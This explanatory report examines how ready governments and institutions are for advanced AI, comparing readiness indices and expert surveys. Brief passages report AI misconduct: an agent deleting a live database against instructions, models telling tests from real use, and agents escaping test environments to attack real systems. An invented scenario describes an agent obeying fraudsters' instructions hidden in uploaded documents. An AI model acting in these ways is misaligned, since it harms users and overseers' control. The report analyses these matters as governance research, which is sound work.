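# Are institutions ready for advanced AI? What experts agree and disagree about

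## What does it mean to be ready for advanced AI?

Readiness for advanced AI is how well governments, companies and the public can use very capable AI systems and cope with the harm those systems may cause. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or near the frontier of capability, and the more capable systems that developers expect to build next. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in England. International bodies, consultancies and universities now score countries on their preparedness, poll experts, convene scientific panels and collect records of AI accidents.

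Much of the concern centres on AI agents, systems that use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes consumer products including a Meta agent that books event tickets and tracks expenses from a watch, and an OpenAI agent that builds and tests an app on one computer while the user works on another. Specialist systems go further. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that an OpenAI cybersecurity model, open only to approved customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the company's own figures for how much of its research work agents finish without human intervention. The share was 46% for tasks that would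 take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users, and some work that looked complete contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

### Adoption readiness and risk readiness

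People use "readiness" to mean two things. Adoption readiness is how well an institution can use AI and benefit from it. Risk readiness is how well it can foresee, detect, limit and recover from harm caused by AI.

Most published measures concern adoption. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which covers 174 countries as of 2023, is typical. IMF staff collect indicators in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour markets, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The indicators include broadband subscriptions, science graduates, tariff rates and the reliability of the postal service. The staff rescale each indicator linearly, so that the lowest value in the sample becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They then average the indicators within each area, and average the four area scores.

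A 1 on an indicator marks the best country in the sample, which may still fall short of what the technology requires. In the overall score, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another: a country with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the first three areas and 0.2 in regulation gets 0.65, the same as a country with 0.65 throughout. The regulation area also has little to do with AI accidents, since it measures how well the law adapts to digital business and how good the government is in general.

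Other measures have a similar slant. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) compares six established indices by their main dimensions. Four have a main dimension that includes policy, regulation or governance, but none has one for testing AI systems or responding to accidents. In the Boston Consulting Group's assessment of more than 75 economies, readiness means having the capabilities and institutions to take advantage of the changes AI brings, according to Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China*.

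The two kinds of readiness have started to overlap. The consultancy Oxford Insights used to rate governments on their readiness to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition of its *Government AI Readiness Index*, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) replaced that with a wider question, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" The index covers 195 countries and has 69 indicators under six headings. One heading, Resilience, includes preparation for new risks to national safety and security, so a government's handling of harm now counts towards its score, though most of the index still measures the means to use and spread AI.

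An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a ministry of social benefits has an AI strategy, a modern cloud contract, clean data and well-trained staff. An AI agent reads each claim, checks it against tax records and pays it, and waiting times have fallen from six weeks to two days. The ministry would score very well on an adoption index. One Friday, the supplier replaces the agent's model with a newer version, which obeys instructions that fraudsters have hidden in uploaded medical certificates. Over the weekend, the agent pays thousands of false claims. On Monday, nobody is sure who has the authority to switch it off. The staff can't understand its logs, and nobody had tested the new version on forged documents. Two other ministries use the same agent and learn of the fraud from the newspapers. The clerks who once processed claims by hand have left, so switching off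 the agent also stops the honest payments. The supplier and the fraudsters are both abroad, and the ministry has no contacts there.

Few real ministries have handed this much over to AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, describes adoption as often informal and limited to individual tasks. It also warns that "shadow AI" is a growing risk as access to the tools outpaces formal guidance. Banning AI would not make a ministry ready, because the ministry would still receive forgeries made with AI and its staff would get less practice in spotting how such systems fail.

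### What risk readiness consists of

The invented ministry lacked six things, and between them they make up risk readiness:

- Legal authority: a named official or agency can demand information from a developer or supplier, order changes and stop a system.
- Technical staff: the institution employs, or can call on at short notice, people who understand how the systems work and fail.
- Testing: those people examine a system before release and again after every important change. This includes red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to make the system misbehave.
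- Incident reporting: operators have a duty and a channel to report harm and near misses, and the reports reach others who run the same system.
- Emergency response: staff have rehearsed how to cut a system's permissions, return to an earlier version, put people back in charge or shut it down, and they review what happened afterwards.
- Cooperation across borders: governments exchange warnings and practise together, because developers, users and attackers are often in different countries.

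These components correspond closely to the framework in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group of contributors with members from Europe and elsewhere. The report defines governance readiness as how prepared a country is to address the risks of frontier AI, and bases its assessment on arrangements that outsiders can verify. It applies the framework to 24 countries and finds institutions and organisation further along than testing, verification and accountability. It also recommends that evaluators separate what a model could do by itself from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and that they test the whole system with its tools and permissions. As an example of joint practice, it cites public health, where the World Health Organization ran a multinational outbreak exercise in April 2026.

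An average of its components is a poor guide to risk readiness, because the components depend on each other and a single missing one can undo the rest. A regulator with the power to halt an AI system gains little from that power without staff who can tell when to use it, and those staff will learn of problems late if nobody has to report them.

Different harms also call for different mixtures of prevention and response. Fraud and cyberattacks happen often and spread quickly, so fast reporting and containment matter most. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily restore it, might leave no time to respond. The World Internet Conference paper therefore calls for testing before deployment, with capability limits fixed in advance, wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. An institution could be fairly ready for fraud and cyberattacks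 but hardly ready for loss of control, and a survey question about "AI risk" in general will not show the difference.

### Who counts as an expert

Judging readiness takes knowledge of both AI systems and institutions, and few people have both. Machine-learning researchers know what the systems can do. Safety specialists study how the systems might deceive people or escape control. Economists follow productivity, wages and jobs, while security officials plan for hostile states and criminals. Foreign-policy analysts know how governments bargain and whether they keep agreements. Professional forecasters may know less about AI than any of these groups, but they are practiced at estimating probabilities and have a record that others can check, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

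The answer depends on which group is asked, partly because people's training affects which risks they focus on. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* recounts that when WIRED asked people from several fields about the dangers of AI, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned about its use in operating nuclear systems, the biologist Steph Guerra of RAND about dangerous pathogens, and Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project about jobs. Khlaaf also objected that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Self-selection matters too, because people who think AI may be catastrophic have more reason to become safety specialists than people who think the danger is remote. A high estimate of the danger from safety specialists therefore reflects both what they have learned and who chose the field. The same caution applies to optimism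 among people who build AI for a living.

Small samples make expert surveys noisy. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. The highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The highest figure might have been quite different if the newspaper had approached another mathematics department.

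Poll results also depend on who can take part and how terms are defined. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026, accepting anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Fewer of the same researchers would probably have said AGI existed under a stricter definition, such as one that required AI to outperform leading professionals in every occupation.

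### Four kinds of evidence

To produce scored indicators, researchers grade every country or company on the same list of features and combine the grades. Using one list makes the results comparable, but graders see mostly what institutions publish. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), from a think tank in Washington, cautions that government strategies do not automatically produce real-world results. Iida and colleagues rank China 8th, up from 23rd a year before, but believe its true position is higher because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. They also changed their question and method in that edition, so the 15-place rise is not a simple measure of progress.

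Researchers cannot assess the outcomes of events that have not happened yet, so they use surveys and forecasts. These show how widely opinions differ, but a precise-looking number may rest on very little evidence. Alex Turner, a safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at roughly one in three. He said this was an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm*.

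Three terms recur in such studies. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from a quarter of the way up that order to three-quarters of the way up. The median can mislead without the range, because it doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Two groups may both have a median estimate of 10% for the probability of some disaster, but a group with a range of 8% to 12% agrees far more closely than one with a range of 1% to 50%.

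Members of an expert panel instead review the research together and write one account of it. The best-known such account is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its 2026 edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists, industry and civil society commented on drafts. Such a panel can weigh more research than any single survey respondent has read. But a joint text gives little idea of how many contributors disagreed or by how much, and it goes out of date. The 2026 edition came out in February, and within ten days in November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

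Records of systems and incidents include test results, measurements of how long a task AI can complete, usage data and databases of accidents. Their advantage is that they concern things that happened. In July 2025, for instance, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes, and the platform then separated its development and production databases. But the records are incomplete. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and similar misuse are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Test results have also become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment from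 the evaluation organisation METR, likewise concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Capabilities grow faster than the evidence about their risks. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The difficulty of that choice depends on what experts already agree about.

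Most experts expect AI to bring real benefits within a few years, and Bengio and colleagues find that it is already useful in healthcare, research and education. Most also think institutions are poorly prepared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes foreign-policy experts who disagreed on almost everything except that no one is ready to govern the AI that may be coming. Experts don't agree on the longer-term risks. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Some of the Nordic respondents consider the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and others think nobody knows enough to give a number.

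## What can be checked about governments' readiness?

Anyone can check some parts of a government's readiness from public information, such as whether the country has a law on AI, an institute that tests AI models or an official channel for reporting accidents. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 grades 24 countries on this kind of evidence. Its researchers collected documents instead of polling experts, so other people can repeat the work and challenge the grades.

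### How the 24-country assessment works

The researchers chose countries at different stages of development that publish enough information to assess. Thirteen are high-income countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Saudi Arabia. Eight are upper-middle-income countries, including China, Brazil and South Africa. The other three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are poorer. The framework has six dimensions, which are divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents.

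The researchers answered the questions mainly from laws, government gazettes, regulators' announcements and the membership lists of international bodies. They used news and research reports only to find leads. A law or institution counts if it existed on 31 August 2026. An action, such as an investigation or an emergency exercise, counts if it took place between January 2024 and that date.

The researchers place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D, rather than adding up the answers. Every tier has its own conditions. On incident reporting, a country can reach Tier B with just one of three things: an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, or a formal arrangement for passing information on. Tier A requires both the channel and the duty, and officials must have published a record of receiving or handling a real incident.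 Tier S also requires the arrangement for passing information on, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents listed in public databases.

The researchers describe a country in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They don't give countries an overall score or publish a ranking. Another governance index, *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), scores its 40 countries and sorts them into three groups.

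| Dimension | Share of judgments in Tier S or A | Most widespread indicator | Least widespread indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
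| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Risk mitigation and control of deployment (5) |
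| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Permissions and traceability for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

The 51% in the first row is the share of judgments that fall in the top two tiers, not the share of countries with sound institutions. The dimension has four indicators, each judged in 24 countries, which makes 96 judgments. Sixteen countries reach the top two tiers for standards and seven for resources and capacity to implement. More than half do so on each of the other two indicators, which cover laws and coordination between agencies. Thirteen countries on each brings the total to 49, or 51% of 96. Across all six dimensions, just under 40% of the 528 judgments are in the top two tiers.

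More than twice as many countries have stable arrangements for writing standards as for the resources and capacity to govern. Part of the gap comes from the researchers' criteria. For Tier A on standards, a country needs national standards, which may be exact copies of international ones, a participating seat on the international standards committee for AI, and one further item such as a published plan. For Tier A on resources, it needs a permanent body or post, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, and at least one of a dedicated budget, a public register of systems, a training programme or an inspection report. A country with a well-funded regulator but only voluntary guidance for its ministries would miss Tier A on resources.

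The standard for laws is even lower. A bill before parliament counts as a dedicated rule, and a single investigation of an AI product counts as regulatory action. A country with both gets Tier A, which means it has "relatively stable arrangements" for AI law, even if it hasn't passed one.

Other sources suggest that the gap is nonetheless real. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that 30 of 36 countries have at least one institution responsible for AI in the public sector, and that 32 run some kind of AI training for government. Only 13 offer training in using AI for public services, and only 13 in using it for policymaking. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues count 13 countries whose AI strategies include a commitment to monitor risks, but only four whose strategies include a detailed method for assessing them. These studies cover different countries and address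 different questions, but in both, more governments have institutions or commitments than have the skills and methods to support them.

### Incidents, emergencies and income

Incident reporting matters most for fraud and cyberattacks, but it is one of the weakest items. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, about ten for responding to incidents, and only six for reporting them. Fourteen have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, but only seven have them for sending warnings abroad and taking part in joint exercises.

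The World Internet Conference identifies five capacities relevant to catastrophic risks, including loss of control: safety research, adversarial testing, control over deployment, independent verification, and cross-border warnings and exercises. None is stable in more than 11 of the 24 countries. Control over deployment, which includes the ability to suspend or withdraw a system, is stable in five countries.

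To reach Tier A on control over deployment, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government with strong powers but no occasion to use them therefore falls into a lower tier, alongside governments with much weaker powers, so the 19 countries below Tier A are not all powerless. Incident reporting is graded the same way, and a country needs a published case as well as a channel and a legal duty. The researchers reason that adopting a rule is different from carrying it out, which is sensible because nobody knows whether an unused power works.

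High-income countries do better overall, with stronger rules, research, specialist bodies and compliance checks. The upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones do about equally well overall, well below the high-income group. The upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and monitoring but lag on accountability and international coordination. In the three poorer countries, the worst gaps are in technical safety and accountability. With only three countries in that group, its result on a dimension with four indicators rests on 12 judgments, so moving one judgment to a different tier could change the result by eight percentage points. Income explains only part of the pattern, since countries at similar overall levels have different strengths.

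### What public documents leave out

Documents show what a government has arranged, but they reveal much less about how well it performs. The researchers ask whether a budget for AI governance exists, but not whether it is large enough. A single emergency exercise in 32 months counts, even if the staff taking part failed to shut the system down. Requiring records of real action helps, because a government cannot reach Tier A on incident reporting with written policies alone. But a record that officials handled an incident may not show whether they handled it well.

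The method also favours governments that publish a lot, the same problem Iida and colleagues had with China. The World Internet Conference researchers acknowledge in their appendix that a "No" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, and the arrangement may still exist. They add that official websites are easier to search in some countries than in others, and they caution against extending the findings to countries outside the sample.

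The assessment counts a rule only if it deals specifically with AI or mentions AI systems, so it understates readiness wherever governments rely on general laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. For example, if a country requires its banks to report every serious computer failure, its regulator would learn of a failed AI agent at a bank, but the assessment would give the country no credit for that requirement. The assessment can also overstate readiness, because it counts EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy and allows one fact to support several indicators. A single EU law can therefore improve many judgments at once without showing whether any of the three governments can enforce it.

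The graders' affiliations may also matter, because China is one of the 24 countries graded. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Everyone in the writing group belongs to a Chinese university or institute or to the World Internet Conference itself. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. One of the indicators also gives countries credit for publishing safety benchmarks, which are sets of standard tests for AI models, and the Beijing institute has published one.

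None of this shows that the grades are biased. The researchers publish the conditions for every tier, so a sceptic can regrade one country on one indicator. They recorded the document, date and web address behind each judgment and had people check the evidence. They describe the result as scholarly interpretation that doesn't represent the views of any institution or country. They also refuse to rank countries, which leaves less to gain from a generous grade. Still, a second team from other countries should regrade a sample before anyone relies heavily on small differences between indicators.

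The assessment covers only civilian uses of AI, though it acknowledges that military AI is an important part of AI safety. Several of the 24 governments have large armed forces, and a stable emergency plan for civilian systems is not evidence that a defence ministry could contain an AI system that failed in a crisis.

### Laws in force and government testers

Governments mean quite different things by a law on AI. The EU has one comprehensive act that places different duties on different kinds of system. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the power to enforce them began only in August 2026. The World Internet Conference researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of that month, so their grades could reflect at most four weeks of enforcement.

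South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. China has separate rules for generative AI services, for labelling AI-made content and for systems that imitate human company, and it has issued official opinions on AI agents. Japan's act promotes AI research and use, with separate guidelines for business. In the United States, federal memoranda set out what government agencies must do about AI, not what developers may release. Some American rules are state laws, such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law. The researchers let state rules count towards a country's grade and note where they apply, so a country can earn credit for a rule that covers only part of it.

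To apply a law on dangerous models, a government needs people who can test them, and several governments have set up institutes to do so. The UK AI Security Institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, based on its evaluations of more than 30 systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Institutes from several countries belong to an international network and have run joint tests of models, including one on agents in July 2025. Australia and New Zealand are among the countries setting up institutes, according to Iida and colleagues, and Kenya is the network's only member from sub-Saharan Africa.

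The World Internet Conference assessment records whether a country has one of these institutes, but not how many testers it employs, how much computing power they have or whether developers let them examine models before release. An institute with five employees therefore earns the same "Yes" as one with two hundred. The indicator for adversarial testing comes closer to measuring what institutes can do, because it calls for published results on specific models. But those results can come from any domestic institution, including a company testing its own model, so a good grade does not prove that the government has its own testers. Fewer than 40% of the countries have stable arrangements for adversarial testing.

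### The adoption indices

Most of the better-known rankings measure how ready countries are to adopt AI, and economists have good reason to want this measured. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, treats preparedness as a main reason some countries will gain more productivity from AI than others.

A country's standing can vary widely from one index to another, as India's does. India scores 0.49 out of 1 on the IMF index and ranks 72nd of 174 countries, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. Iida and colleagues rank it 27th of 195 in the Oxford Insights index. India ties with Singapore for second place, behind Saudi Arabia, in a ten-country index that the research company Public First built from a survey of public servants.

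All three results can be right because they measure different things. The IMF's indicators include telephone lines per 100 people, years of schooling and the share of people with social protection, and India, a large and still fairly poor country, does badly on measures like these. Oxford Insights gives weight to national policy, and India scores 96 out of 100 for policy and 55 for the development and spread of AI. Public First measures what officials think and do, and found that 83% of Indian public servants are optimistic about AI. So India has ambitious plans, keen officials and weak infrastructure. None of the three results measures whether an Indian ministry could stop a failing AI agent.

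The contrast is even sharper for France, because the two indices are meant to measure something similar. The Oxford Insights index, by Iida and colleagues, places France second in the world and gives it 97 out of 100 for public-sector adoption. Public First places it last of ten countries, with 42 out of 100. Oxford Insights looks at whether digital policy encourages experiments with AI and how well the government delivers services online. Public First asks officials whether they have approved tools, training and clear rules. France seems to do much better when assessed from the outside than when its officials are asked about their own work.

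Oxford Insights and Public First also disagree across the ten countries as a group. The rank correlation between their orderings is about −0.6, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Ten hand-picked countries can't establish a general rule, but a government that wants to look ready has some choice about which ranking to quote.

The IMF funds its own index. Its staff tried a second statistical method for combining the indicators and got equivalent results, so the choice of method hardly affects them. What the indicators measure matters more, and many of them rest on people's perceptions. The IMF advises using the index to find areas for improvement and not to rank countries, but IndiaAI, an Indian government website, reported the ranks.

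Oxford Insights produces the Government AI Readiness Index and also supports governments in their work on AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre supported an earlier edition, the *2019 Government AI Readiness Index* (2019). The first version of the 2025 edition, published in December 2025, contained incorrect scores and rankings. Oxford Insights replaced them in January 2026, so anyone quoting a 2025 rank should check which version it comes from.

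ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026) states that Google sponsored its survey of 3,335 public servants. Public First carried out the survey for the Center for Data Innovation. The report's recommendations include working with trusted technology providers and writing procurement rules that support cloud-based AI products. Google sells such products, so these recommendations deserve more suspicion than the survey answers.

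Public First reports that 74% of the public servants surveyed use AI. Where employers provide few approved tools, 64% of enthusiastic users have used personal logins, and 70% have used AI for work without their manager's knowledge. In workplaces with weak guidance, 64% of staff don't know whom to ask for help. A ministry cannot test, record or switch off tools it doesn't know its staff are using. The countries' own documents would be unlikely to reveal this hidden use, which is a good reason to survey officials as well as read laws.

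The Resilience score in the Oxford Insights index comes closer to measuring risk readiness, and it can differ greatly from a country's overall rank. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall and scores 97 out of 100 for public-sector adoption, but only 43 for Resilience. Kenya ranks 68th overall and scores 62 for adoption and 71 for Resilience. But the Resilience score also covers how governments handle AI's effects on society, the economy and the environment.

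## How do experts rate governments' readiness?

Most experts surveyed on the subject think governments are poorly prepared for advanced AI. Their answers can cover matters that public documents leave out, such as how slowly an agency reacts or how few of its staff understand the systems it buys. In the spring and summer of 2026, three organisations surveyed foreign-policy experts, American national security practitioners and the staff of a large insurance company. All three groups were pessimistic, but they answered different questions, and some of the best-known results are weaker than the headlines suggest.

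### Foreign-policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran its survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal write in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the council emailed its own members and those of an international network of foreign-policy institutes. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Of the roughly 230 people who gave details about themselves, 84% were in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Nearly three-quarters rated their knowledge of international relations four or five out of five, but only 39% rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly, so they are better placed to judge how governments behave than what AI will be able to do.

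The most quoted result is that only 5% of respondents expect domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents judged how well regulators, courts and civic infrastructure "in different countries" would have kept pace with AI capabilities by 2035. They chose from five answers: badly lagging, mostly lagging, neither lagging nor keeping pace, mostly keeping pace, and broadly keeping pace. The 5% presumably combines the last two. About 237 people reached this question, so 5% is roughly 12 people.

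The respondents were making a forecast, although Brandt and Segal summarise the answers as if they described institutions today. Each respondent had to give one answer for all countries, however well or badly governed. They were comparing institutions with frontier capabilities, which the instructions defined as whatever is technically possible at the time in question. Someone could therefore expect regulators to lag well behind the 2035 frontier and still expect them to deal tolerably with the AI that most people use.

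Over 80% of respondents expect international governance of AI to be fragmented. They answered on a slider whose low end meant that each major country runs its own competing framework, and whose high end, scored as 100, meant that all major countries follow common rules and have ways to enforce them. The median answer was 29, and any answer below 50 counted as expecting fragmentation. The high end is a very high standard, which governments rarely meet for any technology. Fragmentation also doesn't necessarily mean that governments are unready, since two countries with incompatible rules may both be able to stop a dangerous system at home. Fragmentation matters most for harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks.

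The questionnaire listed seven events, including a serious AI accident, a binding treaty and a conflict between the United States and China, and asked respondents how much each would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought that an accident or a treaty would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected an accident to have minimal consequences. The Council on Foreign Relations also announced that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but the questionnaire didn't ask which trigger was most likely. Most of these experts believe an accident would prompt governments to act, but they did not say that one is likely or that governments will do nothing without one.

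Low expectations of governments don't depend on one view of where AI is going. The same people disagreed about the technology itself. 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier systems in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens, and few answers fell in between. Yet fewer than 20% expected governance to be fairly coherent. Even if all of those people belonged to the smaller group, most of that group would still expect fragmentation.

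Respondents' main concerns about slow institutions included job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Nearly 70% expected the leading AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state group. If they are right, hiring more regulators could still leave a government unable to regulate effectively.

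### National security practitioners

People who have worked inside a government can say more about why it is slow. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The researchers, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, most commonly in the Departments of Defense and State. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

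When asked to select the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and business. All three are gaps in institutions rather than technology. The 41% who didn't choose speed may still consider it a problem, just not among the most significant.

In their written answers, respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that government therefore relies on AI companies' claims about their own products. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others pointed to years of underinvestment in testing and the lack of any process for deciding how to respond to warning signs. These practitioners think the US government is short of at least two of the six components of risk readiness, technical staff and testing, and has weak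 arrangements for emergencies.

The practitioners rated testing and evaluation as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, and international coordination as the least effective. Many also wrote that the government can't yet do this testing by itself, which makes the shortage of testers more worrying. Their low rating for coordination contrasts with the CFR's fragmentation result, perhaps because people who run security agencies care less about common global rules than people who study diplomacy.

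The survey also asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, misreports the median as the share of respondents who expect such a scenario. The interquartile range ran from 15% to 75%, and the answers clustered at both ends, so the median hardly represents a shared view.

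The same respondents gave much lower figures for mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that an AI-caused catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put it lower. Since that period is longer than ten years, many of them must have in mind a loss of control that falls well short of such a catastrophe. Some described a gradual loss, in which officials hand over so many tasks that nobody fully knows what AI does, and the staff who once did the work lose their skills. A government could prepare by recording what it has automated and making sure that people can still do the essential jobs.

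Tkeshelashvili and colleagues highlight the finding that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. They compared each person's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 with the highest risk of catastrophe that person thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the probability in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one.

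That makes about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the 111, but in the foreword the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents take this view. The 16% whose probability and limit fell within the same range are also ambiguous, because either figure could be the higher one. The people left out didn't necessarily disagree, and 24% of those who answered the question about an acceptable limit said they were too uncertain to name one. The result shows that many practitioners, though not necessarily most, regard the present course as too risky by their own standards.

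The researchers acknowledge the survey's limitations. The sample isn't representative and probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. All respondents live in the United States, so their complaints may not apply elsewhere. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the ones near the top. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have given more respectable answers than they would have alone.

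The survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and is a partner in the wider project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. A funder's concerns can still affect which questions a survey includes, and this survey has several about losing control of AI but none in which respondents grade the government's overall readiness. The funding is less of a reason to doubt the complaints about procurement and missing expertise, because respondents wrote those in their own words.

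The survey closed on 15 July, before most people knew of that month's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked real systems. This timing probably made the results milder, and a survey begun in August might have found less confidence that operators can regain control. Even before the incidents were widely known, none of the respondents who answered the optional cybersecurity questions were highly confident that operators could rein in an AI agent that exceeded its limits, and 48% of them said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

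### Insurance staff

The French insurer AXA has asked about AI for longer than either think tank. In its 2023 survey of almost 3,500 risk experts from 50 countries, only 7% thought public authorities were ready to deal with AI and 16% thought companies were, according to Insurance Journal. Almost two-thirds wanted a pause in research into AI and other disruptive technologies.

Three years later, the answers are much the same. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as the experts' top emerging risk, ahead of climate change and up from fourth in 2025. Only 9% of the experts who chose AI as a top risk think public authorities are well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% do. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026) gives 11% for 2025 and says that neither the EU's AI Act nor three years of public debate has changed the experts'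 assessment.

The movement from 7% to 11% to 9% is weak evidence of a trend. AXA revised both its panel and its list of risks in 2026. The groups may also differ, because Insurance Journal describes the 7% as a share of all the experts, while the 9% covers only those who picked AI among their five biggest risks. People who worry about AI more than other dangers are probably more inclined to think that governments are unready for it, so confidence among all 4,345 experts in the 2026 survey may well be higher than 9%.

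AXA also defines "expert" broadly. In its *Future Risks Report* (2025), 82% of the experts worked for the company, mainly in risk management, and the rest came from its professional networks. According to a footnote, the survey included all staff, not just those with expertise in specific areas. By 2026 the share from AXA had reached 89%, according to L'ADN. These respondents know a lot about risk, but few are likely to know whether a ministry can test a language model. Most also work in insurance, which probably helps explain why 89% of those surveyed in 2025 agreed that insurers have an important role in protecting against future risks.

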